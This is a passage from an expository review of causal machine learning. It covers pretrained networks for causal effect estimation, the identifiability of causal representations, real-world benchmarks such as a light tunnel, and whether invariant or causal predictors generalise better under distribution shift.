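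Finding the one true graph may not be necessary. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, start with all the candidate models that fit the passive data. They look for an intervention on which two candidates disagree, carry it out, and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result. They stop when no intervention within a cost limit would separate the remaining candidates. If the true model was among the original candidates, all those that remain correctly predict the result of every permitted intervention, a guarantee that more passive data could not give.

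Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on neural networks that read three-digit images in which ink colour tracked digit size. Ordinary image networks made no errors on held-out images, but they disagreed with shape-based labels 26% of the time on images with a single digit edited. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what a network was responding to. The guarantee failed when a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate model relied on. Twenty random checks then showed that 69% of the certificates covering that unit were false. In most sciences nobody can be sure that the true model is among the candidates, so random checks like these seem essential.

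Changes in conditions that occur without an experiment can also reveal the direction of an arrow. In the example of the Austrian and Swiss weather stations, only one mechanism differs between the countries if altitude causes temperature, but two differ if temperature causes altitude. Under the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, someone who did not know which variable was the cause could therefore infer that it was altitude.

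### Networks trained on simulated causes

In 2025 two groups trained neural networks to estimate causal effects from a table of passive data without producing a graph. Both built on the earlier idea of prior-data fitted networks, which are trained once on a vast number of simulated tables and can then process a new table in seconds. The best-known example, TabPFN, makes ordinary predictions.

*CausalPFN* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that each kind of patient has some chance of being treated and some chance of going untreated. To make a training example, the developers take a real or synthetic table, choose some columns as patient characteristics, and relabel two others as the expected outcomes with and without treatment. A random function of the characteristics then determines who is treated, and the network receives only the outcome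 that matches each patient's treatment status. The simulator keeps both outcomes, so it can check the network's answer against them.

*Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, including Schölkopf, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. The researchers draw whole SCMs at random, some with hidden confounders. From each SCM they generate a table of observational data and the results of interventions, and they train the network to predict those results from the table.

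The limits on passive data apply to both networks. Given identical records from the two drug worlds, a network must return the same answer for both. Balazadeh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, an ideal version of their method converges on the true effect only if the passive data determine the effect in the simulated worlds. Do-PFN's training includes worlds where the passive data do not determine the effect, and in those it can at best report a wide range of possible effects. In tests with an unobserved confounder, its stated uncertainty was about right.

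### How the pre-trained networks score

On 310 benchmark tasks, CausalPFN had the best average rank of 12 methods at estimating how effects vary between individuals. The patients or workers in these benchmarks are mostly real, but a model generated their outcomes so that the true effects would be known. Balazadeh and colleagues also tested CausalPFN on five real marketing trials, where it had to rank customers by how much an advertisement would influence them. It scored 0.952 on average, just ahead of the best conventional method at 0.944, although it did worse on the full tables than on samples of 50,000 rows. These trials were randomised, so they did not test whether CausalPFN can handle confounding.

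Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on data about smartphone sales and law school admissions. Its estimates were closer than its competitors' to the "true" effects, but those effects were calculated from a model fitted to a causal graph that people had agreed on. The result shows that Do-PFN can approximate the estimates an analyst would get from the graph, but it doesn't show whether the graph is right.

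Independent tests are less favourable. Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, simulated patients using frequencies from real medical records. In one scenario, a surgical step lowers the risk of pancreatitis by 6.2 percentage points. With 200 patients per sample, the results were:

| Method | Average error (percentage points) | 95% intervals that contained the true effect |
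|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 5.9 | 76.8% |
| CausalPFN | 3.0 | 76.3% |
| Logistic regression with weighting | 0.5 | 94.9% |

The last method, which is decades old, estimates each patient's chance of getting the treatment they got and gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unlikely. The simulation had no hidden confounders, so CausalPFN's assumptions held. Balazadeh and colleagues had already found that CausalPFN was severely overconfident on data unlike its training examples, and had proposed a correction that widens its intervals.

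Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, compared CausalPFN, Do-PFN and a third network, CausalFM, on 40 simulated worlds. For each world they prepared several versions of the data, such as one that included the confounder and another that included only a variable on the causal path, as in the front-door formula. No causal network was consistently best. In three of the four main versions, the most accurate method was TabPFN combined with a formula people chose to suit the available variables. When Jung and colleagues reversed the confounding but kept the effect the same, CausalPFN's estimates still changed. When they doubled the effect, Do-PFN's estimates did not grow enough to match.

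They also devised a test with real data from three randomised trials, one of HIV drugs and two of bonuses for unemployed people who found work. They used each method to estimate the effect of treatment on something measured before treatment began, so the right answer was zero for everybody. A simple TabPFN method had the smallest error in two trials and CausalFM in the third. But a method that always estimates zero would get a perfect score. The TabPFN method uses a single predictive model for treated and untreated people, and Mourao and colleagues explain that such methods tend to shrink effects towards zero.

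### Causal modelling or statistical learning?

These networks learn statistically, from examples drawn from one fixed distribution. But each example pairs a simulated world with the result of intervening in it, and people wrote the causal assumptions into the simulator. Robertson and colleagues trained another network on the same simulated worlds to predict ordinary outcomes instead of the results of interventions. It was significantly worse at predicting interventions, so training on the results of interventions improved those predictions.

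The networks are therefore best understood as a fast way to apply causal assumptions that people supply. This fits Sutton's view, since nobody programmed an adjustment formula into them, and also Pearl's, since they still depend on those assumptions. Robertson and colleagues suggest that Do-PFN may infer the graph internally before adjusting for confounders, but nobody has yet looked inside it to check.

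### A test outside simulation

A convincing test needs real outcomes and real confounding. The economist Robert LaLonde designed one in 1986 for methods that estimate a single effect. He replaced the control group of a randomised job-training trial with people from national surveys and found that standard methods often failed to recover the trial's result. The Lalonde benchmarks used for CausalPFN start from these data but replace the outcomes with simulated ones, which makes them a much less convincing test.

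To test methods that recover whole causal graphs, researchers could record a real system of several dozen variables without disturbing it. They would use each method to predict which variables will change when each of the others is set, and to identify where the data leave the answer open. Only then would they carry out the interventions and check the predictions. Comparing each method's graph with one drawn by experts would be a weaker test, because the experts may be wrong.

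A test of a causal discovery method should compare it with sorting variables by variance, ordinary regression, and the prediction that no variable affects another. The system being tested needs many real effects and many absent ones, so that no method can win by always giving the same answer. Changing the units of measurement should not change the method's predictions. Clearly outperforming these simple baselines in several unrelated systems would be strong evidence that causal discovery works outside simulation. Biologists can now silence thousands of genes one at a time, which makes a test on this scale practical.

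## Can a system find the causal variables for itself?

Such a test would start from a list of genes whose activity biologists already know how to measure. Most raw data come without a list like that. A photograph is a grid of pixels, and Moran and Aragam (2025) point out in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* that changing one pixel generally has no causal meaning. People change the size, colour or position of an object, and the pixels change as a result. Someone therefore has to supply the variables for a causal model, a weakness it shares with symbolic systems such as MYCIN.

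Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, describe the discovery of causal variables in raw data as a central problem for AI and causality. In symbols, the raw data X come from hidden causal variables S through a map g:

X = g(S)

The variables in S follow an SCM, and g turns their values into the recorded data X. For photographs of a room, S might contain each object's position and the lamp's brightness, and g would cover the optics of the room and the camera. The learner receives only X and has to work out S, the graph over S, and g.

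Moran and Aragam also give an example from genetics. Readings for thousands of genes may reflect a much smaller number of biological processes, each of which raises or lowers the activity of many genes together. A learner might find variables in these readings that nobody has named yet.

### Why snapshots are not enough

Suppose each photograph shows one disc, and the discs differ only in size (S₁) and brightness (S₂). Measure both in standard deviations from the average, and assume that they are independent and follow bell curves. A learner might describe the same photographs with two mixtures instead:

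Z₁ = (S₁ + S₂)/√2, Z₂ = (S₂ − S₁)/√2

Each mixture has mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. For variables like these, zero covariance means independence, so the mixtures have the same joint distribution as size and brightness. They also contain the same information, since size is (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2 and brightness is (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2. With a suitably altered g, they produce the same photographs, so more photographs would not help us choose between the descriptions. But the descriptions differ when somebody intervenes, because making a disc one unit brighter changes one variable in the first description and both in the second.

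The mixtures come from rotating the axes by 45 degrees, and any other angle would work too. If g is linear, the original variables can be recovered as long as they don't follow bell curves, because rotating independent variables then makes them dependent. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this to separate signals that have been added together.

If g is nonlinear, assuming that the variables don't follow a bell curve is no longer enough to identify them. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) describes how one can stretch each variable until it does follow a bell curve, rotate the variables, and undo the stretching, which gives different variables that are still independent. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) gives a more general construction, which Darmois published in 1952. It starts with any two quantities, keeps the first, and replaces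 the second with its rank among cases that have the same value of the first. The ranks are spread evenly whatever the first value is, so they are independent of it. This still works if one scrambles the data beforehand, so almost any quantity could pass as an independent component.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) brought this problem to the attention of people who train neural networks. Many researchers were then trying to learn "disentangled" representations, in which each learned number tracks one property of the picture. Locatello and colleagues proved that for any set of independent variables with a smooth enough distribution, infinitely many other sets fit the data equally well but mix all the original variables together. They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods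 on seven data sets. The random starting point and the tuning seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. They also did not find that disentangled models needed fewer examples for later tasks.

The theorem does not rule out success on real data, which may have structure that a method can exploit, but it means the method has to assume some such structure.

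Causal variables are even harder to find, because they usually depend on one another. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues point out in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) that a learner could replace the causal variables with their independent noise terms. For example, it might describe a weather station by its altitude and by how warm it is for its altitude. This description has no arrow from altitude to temperature, yet it fits the records just as well.

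### What breaks the tie

Extra information can rule out the wrong description. Here is what three kinds of it would show about the discs:

| Extra information | Size and brightness | The two mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| A second photograph of each disc after only its brightness has changed | One variable changes | Both change |
| A film in which size changes slowly (correlation between frames 0.9) and brightness flickers (0.1) | Each is unrelated to the other's previous value | Z₁ has a correlation of −0.4 with the previous Z₂ |
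| A second set of photographs, after an intervention that raises the variance of brightness to 4 | Only brightness has a new distribution, and the two stay independent | Both variances become 2.5, and the correlation becomes 0.6 |

If size and brightness changed at the same rate, the correlation in the last column would be zero and the film would not separate the two descriptions. A method would then need some other feature of the data, such as departures from the bell curve.

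Another approach is to restrict g. Moran and Aragam discuss "anchor features", measurements that each depend on only one hidden variable, such as a gene that belongs to a single process. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) assumes that small changes to different variables move the data in perpendicular directions. This leaves only rotations to rule out, and the variables' independence rules them out if the variables do not follow bell curves. These restrictions need no extra data, but they are hard to check without already knowing the variables.

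### Two interventions for each hidden variable

Von Kügelgen and colleagues ask what interventions can reveal when nobody knows the form of g or of the causal mechanisms. Their main theorem assumes that:

- the number of causal variables, n, is known, and there are no hidden confounders;
- g is smooth, adds no noise, and can be smoothly reversed, so that each picture fixes the values of all the variables;
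- g and the SCM are the same in every data set, apart from the mechanism that somebody changed;
- each intervention affects one variable, cuts it off completely from its causes, and draws its value from a new distribution;
- every combination of values is possible, and faithfulness holds.

Under these conditions, two different interventions on each variable are enough to recover the variables and their graph. Ten variables would require 20 data sets. The two data sets that share a target must be identified as a pair, but the target itself can be unknown. A laboratory could pair data sets this way if it ran the same apparatus at two settings. The ratio between the two new distributions must also rise or fall steadily with the variable.

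The main step of the proof is to divide one distribution by the other. Suppose that brightness follows a bell curve around 0 in one data set and around 1 in the other, with variance 1 in both. The mechanism for size and g are the same in both data sets, so they cancel. The ratio is e^(b − ½), where b is the brightness. A photograph with b = 1.5 is therefore about 2.7 times as common in the second data set as in the first, whatever the size of the disc. Any other description that fits both data sets must give the same ratio and attribute the change to a single variable, so that variable must be brightness, perhaps on a different scale.

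With only two causal variables, one intervention on each is enough to identify them if there is also a data set without interventions and the mechanisms are not finely tuned to one another. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that one intervention per variable is enough for any number of variables. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) gives conditions under which recovering the graph alone requires at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable, even if the number of hidden variables is unknown.

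Two ambiguities remain, and von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that no further interventional data can remove them. The variables come without names, in any order the graph allows, and each has an arbitrary scale. A learner might return the cube of a patient's blood pressure. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains when this matters. If blood pressure is a confounder, the cube works, because patients with the same cube have the same pressure. If blood pressure is the outcome, the cube gives the wrong average effect. Values of 1 and 3 average 2, but their cubes average 14, which is the cube of about 2.4. Someone then needs to measure the outcome directly.

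The condition on interventions is probably the hardest to meet in practice, because someone has to intervene separately on every hidden variable before knowing what the variables are. Biologists can silence a gene without knowing which process it belongs to, but they can't be sure that this disturbs only one process. If an intervention changes only a variable's noise and leaves its causes connected, the description in terms of noise can still fit the data.

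The theorem also assumes unlimited data. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the idea on simulations with two or three variables, and say that their search over graphs and targets becomes intractable with even a moderate number of variables. According to *Beyond identifiability* (2026), researchers still understand little about how such methods behave with finite samples.

### Is it causality that does the work?

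Each kind of extra information about the discs helps because something stays the same. The size of each disc is unchanged between the paired photographs, and the distribution of sizes is unchanged after the intervention. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, argue that many identifiability results depend on this kind of invariance, which need not be causal. They derive 30 published results from one theorem.

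The theorem applies when certain data sets are known to share some property of a subset of the hidden variables. The learner trains an encoder, a network that turns raw data into a few numbers. Some of those numbers must keep the shared property across the data sets and retain all the information about the subset. If including information about any other variable would break the property, those numbers contain information about only the subset, although they may still mix its variables together.

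Yao and colleagues tested this with a change that makes no causal sense, which they called a "nintervention". They simulated a chain S₁ → S₂ → S₃ and replaced S₂ with fresh random values, but kept S₃ dependent on the old ones. In a real intervention, S₃ would have depended on the new values. The method still recovered S₁ and S₃ as a block, with R² scores of 0.86 and 0.87, where 1 is perfect. The score for S₂, which had changed, was 0.07. This suggests that the method does not need genuine interventions.

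This makes the task easier in one respect, because people can use any invariance they know about, whether or not it comes from an experiment. But finding the variables does not show how they affect one another. Yao and colleagues say that learning the graph often still needs explicitly causal assumptions, such as interventions. The approach also still depends on human knowledge, because someone has to know which data sets share a property, even if nobody has to name the variables.

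They also applied the principle to real videos of ants. Biologists had exposed some of the ants to a chemical to learn how it affected grooming. A network trained on hand-labelled frames can classify the remaining frames, but if it makes different errors for treated and untreated ants, the estimated effect will be biased. In one setup, an ordinary network's bias was as large as the effect. Requiring the network to be about equally accurate in every video cut the bias to 20% of the effect on average. This result is useful, but people had chosen grooming as the variable and labelled examples of it, so the network did not discover that variable.

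### A box of light

Testing whether a method finds the right variables requires a real system whose variables are already known. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses a tunnel with a coloured light at one end and a camera at the other. The light passes through two rotating polarisers, and the angle between these filters determines how much of it they block. A computer sets five inputs: the levels of red, green and blue light and the two polariser angles. These inputs are the hidden variables, and the camera images and sensor readings are the raw data.

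The physics is simple and well understood. An ordinary network trained with labels could reliably predict all five inputs from the images, so the images contained the necessary information. Gamella and colleagues also built a noise-free simulator of the tunnel to check whether real-world noise caused any failures. They tested one method from each of three families.

The first, contrastive causal representation learning, was applied to 60,000 images from six data sets, one without interventions and one with interventions on each input. The correlation between its variables and the true ones averaged 0.89 on simulated images but 0.29 on real ones. On the real images, five random starting points also led to very different graphs. These differed from the true graph by 7.6 arrows on average, although five variables have only ten pairs. The method assumes that g is free of noise, which is false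 for a real camera and a flickering light.

The second method compared different views of the same moment, such as an image and a sensor reading. It recovered the colours but not the polariser angles, even though one view was an almost perfect reading of the angle. The part of the network that processed images had not learned to extract the angles. The third method, CITRIS, used time sequences labelled with which input had been changed at each step. Its average R² for matching each learned variable to the right input was only 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data.

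Noise cannot explain the last two failures, because both methods did about as badly on the simulator. Gamella and colleagues reproduced the original experiments, searched widely for good settings and consulted the developers of the first two methods, but they could not rule out that a different network or more data would have helped. The test also covers only g, because the computer generated the causal relationships among the inputs. Still, five dials and a camera make a simpler system than cells or street scenes, so methods meant for those should work on it.

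Newer methods score well in simulations. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) reports average correlations of about 0.95 between the recovered and true variables on synthetic time series, compared with 0.23 to 0.37 for an older method. On real data it evaluates only forecasts, which can't establish that the recovered variables are the true ones, because the mixtures of size and brightness would forecast as well as the originals.

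*Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) reports R² scores of 0.96 and 0.998 on computer-generated images for two groups of variables. These scores measure how well a flexible function can reconstruct the true variables from the learned ones, so learned variables that are mixtures of the true ones could again score perfectly. Neither result overturns the evidence from the light tunnel.

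### Do large networks need the guarantees?

Many people who train large networks would say they no longer have the problem this research solves. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) summarises their argument that a network that has seen enough varied data will develop useful representations without any theorem. GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games support this argument, because they described objects and rules that nobody had listed for the model.

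The impossibility theorem applies to snapshots from a single distribution, so it is a weak answer to this objection. Large networks also learn from videos, from captions in which people name the variables, and sometimes from the results of their own actions. Many vision networks learn by comparing altered copies of the same picture, which are similar to the paired photographs of discs. Moran and Aragam cite proofs that, under suitable assumptions, such copies are enough to identify the properties they share.

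Direct evidence usually comes from linear probes, which are simple regressions that predict a known variable from a network's internal numbers. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) tests DINOv3, a large vision network trained without labels, on images from two artificial worlds. Probes recovered 12 position variables with an average R² of 0.88. Probes on an untrained network of the same design reached 0.66 with a well-chosen setting, although they did much worse on the positions of animals. Training therefore helped, but some of the trained network's score came from having many numbers to combine.

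A probe can predict a variable perfectly even if the network has not separated it from the others. Size is (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2, so a linear probe could read it exactly from the two mixtures. Fitting the probe also requires someone to know what size is and label some examples. For familiar variables a probe may be good enough, since labeling a few examples may take less work than intervening twice on every variable. The guarantees would matter most for variables that nobody can label, such as an unknown process in a cell.

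A fair comparison between a large pretrained model and a method with guarantees could use a device like the light tunnel. Researchers would give both the same unlabelled recordings and have each produce a list of variables, with a value for every image. The large model would probably include colour in its list. The polariser angles would be harder to identify, because they appear only as dimming, slight changes of colour and reflections around the edge of the image.

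The score should penalise mixing, but probe scores do not. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* proposes a score that tests whether each learned variable depends on a true variable when the others are held fixed, then counts the departures from the intended pattern. Separate variables for size and brightness would ideally score 0, while the two mixtures would score 2 because each depends on one extra true variable.

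No one knows the true values of hidden variables in cells or patients. Researchers could instead use the learned variables to estimate a treatment's effect and check the estimate against a randomised trial. If large models passed both kinds of test with few or no labels, researchers would have little practical need for the guarantees. If the models found only variables that people already describe, and a method with guarantees found others that gave estimates matching trial results, the extra interventions would be worthwhile.

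## Do causal predictors hold up better when conditions change?

Many prediction tasks come with a table of named variables, so the first step is to choose which ones to use. An ordinary learner uses every variable that lowers its error, while a causal predictor uses only the direct causes of the target (the variable it predicts). The reason for using only direct causes is that the mechanism that produces the target should stay the same when other things change.

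Suppose the target is Y := f(PA) + U, where PA are its direct causes and the noise U is independent of them. A predictor that has learned f has error U. Intervening on any variable except Y, including its causes, changes neither f nor U, so the average squared error stays equal to the variance of U. This holds however large the intervention is, as long as the data include all the direct causes, no hidden confounder links them to Y, and the learned f is also correct for values that did not occur in training.

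Causal predictors have a worst-case guarantee. Nastl and Hardt (2024) state in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* that no other predictor has a lower maximum error over all possible interventions on the features. Another predictor may still do better after most of these interventions.

### A river and its gauge

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a three-variable example, which is easier to picture as a river. R is the rise in the river that upstream rainfall should produce, L is the river's actual level, and G is the reading on a gauge, all in centimetres above or below average:

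R := U₁, L := R + U₂, G := L + U₃

U₁ and U₂ have variance 10, and U₃ has variance 1. The task is to predict L. Someone then remounts the gauge 10 cm too high, which adds 10 to every reading:

| Predictor of L | Mean squared error in training | After the gauge moves |
|---|---|---|
| R (the cause) | 10 | 10 |
| 0.95 G (the effect) | 0.95 | 91.7 |
| 0.09 R + 0.91 G (both) | 0.91 | 83.6 |

In training, the gauge predicts far better than the rainfall does, so ordinary regression relies on the gauge almost entirely. After the move, predictions that use both variables are 9.1 cm too high on average, which adds about 83 to their mean squared error. Predictions from rainfall alone are no worse than before.

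However, using both variables would still have been better if the gauge had moved by less than about 3.3 cm. Rainfall alone is the safest choice only if the gauge might move a long way. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that when interventions are limited in size, the causal predictor does not always have the lowest worst-case error.

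### Searching for what stays the same

If the direct causes predict the target in the same way everywhere, one can find causes by looking for predictions that stay the same. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) presents a method for this called invariant causal prediction (ICP). It needs data from several environments, such as different places, periods or experiments.

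1. For each subset of the variables, fit a regression and test whether the same coefficients and the same spread of errors fit every environment.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Report the variables that belong to every subset that passed.

The true set of direct causes should pass, so any variable that belongs to all the passing subsets must be a direct cause. For the river, the result depends on what differs between the environments:

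| Variables used to predict the level | Only the gauge differs | Only the rainfall differs | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | pass | fail | fail |
| Rainfall | pass | pass | pass |
| Gauge | fail | fail | fail |
| Rainfall and gauge | fail | pass | fail |
| **Reported causes** | none | rainfall | rainfall |

If only the gauge differs, the river's level has the same distribution in both environments. Even a prediction that uses no variables then passes the invariance test, so ICP returns no causes. It often misses true causes, though its results rarely include a false one.

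ICP also has to test every subset, and 20 variables already have more than a million. It is no use for photographs, where the columns are pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which trains a network Φ to turn the raw data into features. A simple classifier w then makes predictions from those features. The aim is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best possible classifier for Φ in every environment e

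Here Rᵉ is the error in environment e. Suppose U₁ and U₂ both have variance 20 in a second river. The best weight on the gauge is then 0.95 instead of 0.91, so no single w is best for both rivers if Φ includes the gauge. If Φ contains only the rainfall, the best weight is 1 for both rivers.

This problem is hard to solve exactly, so in practice IRM adds a penalty to the ordinary training error. The penalty measures whether scaling the network's output up or down would reduce the error in any one environment.

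### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on pictures of handwritten digits. The label was 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but they flipped a random quarter of the labels, so a model using only shape could get at most 75% right. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, which made it a better predictor than shape. In the test environment, it matched only 10% of the time.

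| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The ordinary network used colour as a shortcut and did far worse than guessing in the test. IRM did almost as well as a network given the pictures without colour. Its training data identified the environment each picture came from, but not that colour was unreliable. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that people usually shuffle their data before training, which destroys the information about environments.

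### Why the success did not carry over

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed that IRM depends on having enough training environments. In the paper's model, some features have the same relationship with the label in every environment, while others have a relationship that varies. If the raw data are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the ideal stable predictor when there are more training environments than varying features. With fewer environments, IRM's solution relies on the varying features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training error than the ideal stable one.

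The coloured digits had two training environments and one varying feature. Photographs of animals might have hundreds of varying features of background, lighting and camera, but few collections come from hundreds of known environments.

When the mixture is nonlinear, more environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that is almost perfect by IRM's standard and behaves almost exactly like the stable predictor on the training data. On data sufficiently far from the training environments, it gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained predictor, and if the varying relationships reverse, it gets almost everything wrong. This is possible because IRM constrains a network's behaviour only on the training data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also found failures in variants of the coloured-digits experiment, most clearly when colour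 was the stable feature and shape the unstable one.

Two of IRM's inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, had already run a broader comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They built DomainBed, which tests methods on seven collections of images, each from several environments, and used it to compare nine methods, including IRM, under the same conditions. When they implemented it carefully, ordinary training on the pooled data matched the best results on every collection.

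Earlier papers had used different networks, data and ways of choosing settings, which made their results hard to compare. Choosing settings is especially difficult when the new environment is unknown. Users of IRM, for example, must decide how heavily to weight its penalty, but they can't test which weight works best in that environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

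### Sixteen tasks with real people

IRM might fail because it does not find the causes. Nastl and Hardt removed this difficulty by having people choose them. They collected 16 prediction tasks about health, work, education, benefits and voting, each with data from different environments, such as different US states or groups of patients. They then sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner:

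- **Causal** features almost certainly affect the target, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- **Arguably causal** features include all of these, plus features that plausibly affect the target or that both affect it and are affected by it.
- **Anticausal** features are almost certainly effects of the target.

For diabetes, four of the 25 features counted as causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, since a diagnosis gives people a reason to change their habits. High blood pressure and heart disease were anticausal.

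Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, picked the best ones using data from the training environments, and tested them in a new environment. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate in both the training and new environments, within the margin of error. Models that used only the arguably causal features came second, and those that used only the causal features came last.

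In seven tasks, models using all features lost significantly less accuracy than causal models when conditions changed. Causal models lost less only when predicting deaths in hospital, where the model stayed stable by predicting the more common outcome for nearly everyone. Causal models also predicted mostly the more common outcome in seven tasks.

Most surprisingly, adding anticausal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks that had them. These features correspond to the river gauge, so the theory suggests they should be the least reliable when conditions change.

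Automatic methods did not help either. On the eight tasks with enough training environments, IRM and four related methods never beat ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. ICP found causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt tried it, and the PC algorithm found them in four of 14. PC also classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly a result.

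Nastl and Hardt may have misclassified some features, so they repeated the tests with single features added or removed and with 500 random subsets per task. Only one task, predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly, produced exceptions. Leaving out the skill that the question tested improved accuracy in new schools. That skill is almost certainly a cause, so this result does not support the case for causal predictors.

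### Mild shifts and missing causes

These results do not contradict the guarantee, because a worst-case guarantee can hold even if the worst case never appears in 16 tasks. Nastl and Hardt say this too, and in their simulations causal features did better only after a strong shift. They question how often the guarantee's conditions hold in practice.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give a small model of skin cancer that shows why they may not. The target has two causes and two symptoms:

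Y := X₁ + X₂ + U, X₃ := Y + U₃, X₄ := Y + U₄

Every noise term has variance 1, including those that produce X₁ and X₂. In a new population, both causes and the symptom X₃ shift upwards by t, while the mechanism for X₄ stays the same. The equations give these mean squared errors for predictors trained on the old population:

| Features used | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause (X₁) | 2 | 3 | 11 |
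| One cause and the stable symptom | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.67 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

Using all four features works best until t exceeds about 1.2, and it still beats using only the causes until t is about 2.4. So ordinary training does better when shifts are mild, as with the river gauge.

The first two rows show what happens when a cause is missing from the data. A predictor that uses only X₁ treats the effect of X₂ as noise with a fixed average, so its predictions are far off when X₂ shifts. Adding a symptom cuts the error from 11 to 1.67, because the symptom also reflects X₂. This could explain why anticausal features helped Nastl and Hardt's models. Diabetes has causes other than education, smoking history, sex and marital status, and high blood pressure may carry information about them.

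An incomplete list of causes therefore comes with no guarantee. This is also a problem for ICP, because if the training environments differed only in X₁, it would return X₁ alone, which is the worst choice in the table.

The fourth row shows that even a complete list of causes may not be the best stable set of variables. Adding a symptom whose mechanism does not change halves the error without making the predictor less stable. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) gives conditions under which a larger stable set like this one has the lowest worst-case error of any predictor. But someone has to know which symptoms will stay stable, and they cannot determine that from the old population's data alone.

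### What newer tests found

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that missing causes explain most of the pattern, particularly hidden confounders that differ between environments. They trained five kinds of model on eight of the same tasks. The average accuracy in new environments was:

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
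| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (minimises the error of the worst group) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx (penalises unequal errors across environments) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Every method did worst when it used only the few features that everyone agrees are causes, so keeping only those features clearly fails. Using all the features instead of just the arguably causal ones made little overall difference, helping two methods and slightly hurting three. This second comparison is the fairer test of the theory, because the arguably causal list is closer to a full set of causes.

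Reddy and colleagues also estimate how much the relationship between features and outcome changes across environments. For seven of the eight tasks, they put the information shared between the outcome and the environment at about 2. A yes-or-no outcome can carry at most one bit of information, so these estimates must be wrong and are poor evidence for hidden confounding.

Some of the tasks themselves provide better evidence. One is to predict who receives food stamps, and US states have different eligibility rules. If the table has no column for the rules, the mechanism that produces the target differs between states, and the guarantee does not apply. Nastl and Hardt add that social scientists expect mechanisms to differ between places. For example, smaller classes may have improved results in Tennessee, but they had much less effect in California.

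Some studies are more favourable to causal predictors. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) trained a model on intensive-care patients aged 75 or under and tested it on older ones. The model used only variables that a causal discovery method had selected, and it remained accurate. But a version that also used the other variables was more accurate, which is consistent with Nastl and Hardt's findings.

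*CAFE* (2026) uses an estimated causal graph to guide a program that builds new features out of existing ones. On US census data, its models kept 91.4–95.2% of their performance when the data changed from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, a competing program that used only correlations produced features that did worse than the raw data. This is evidence that causal information can help under natural shifts. But *CAFE* uses the graph as a loose guide rather than discarding everything that isn't a cause, so its success is consistent with the other findings.

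### When unlabelled data help

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) predicts that, if mechanisms are independent of one another, unlabelled examples will help a learner only when the target causes the features. The paper calls this case anticausal learning, and uses "causal learning" for when the features cause the target.

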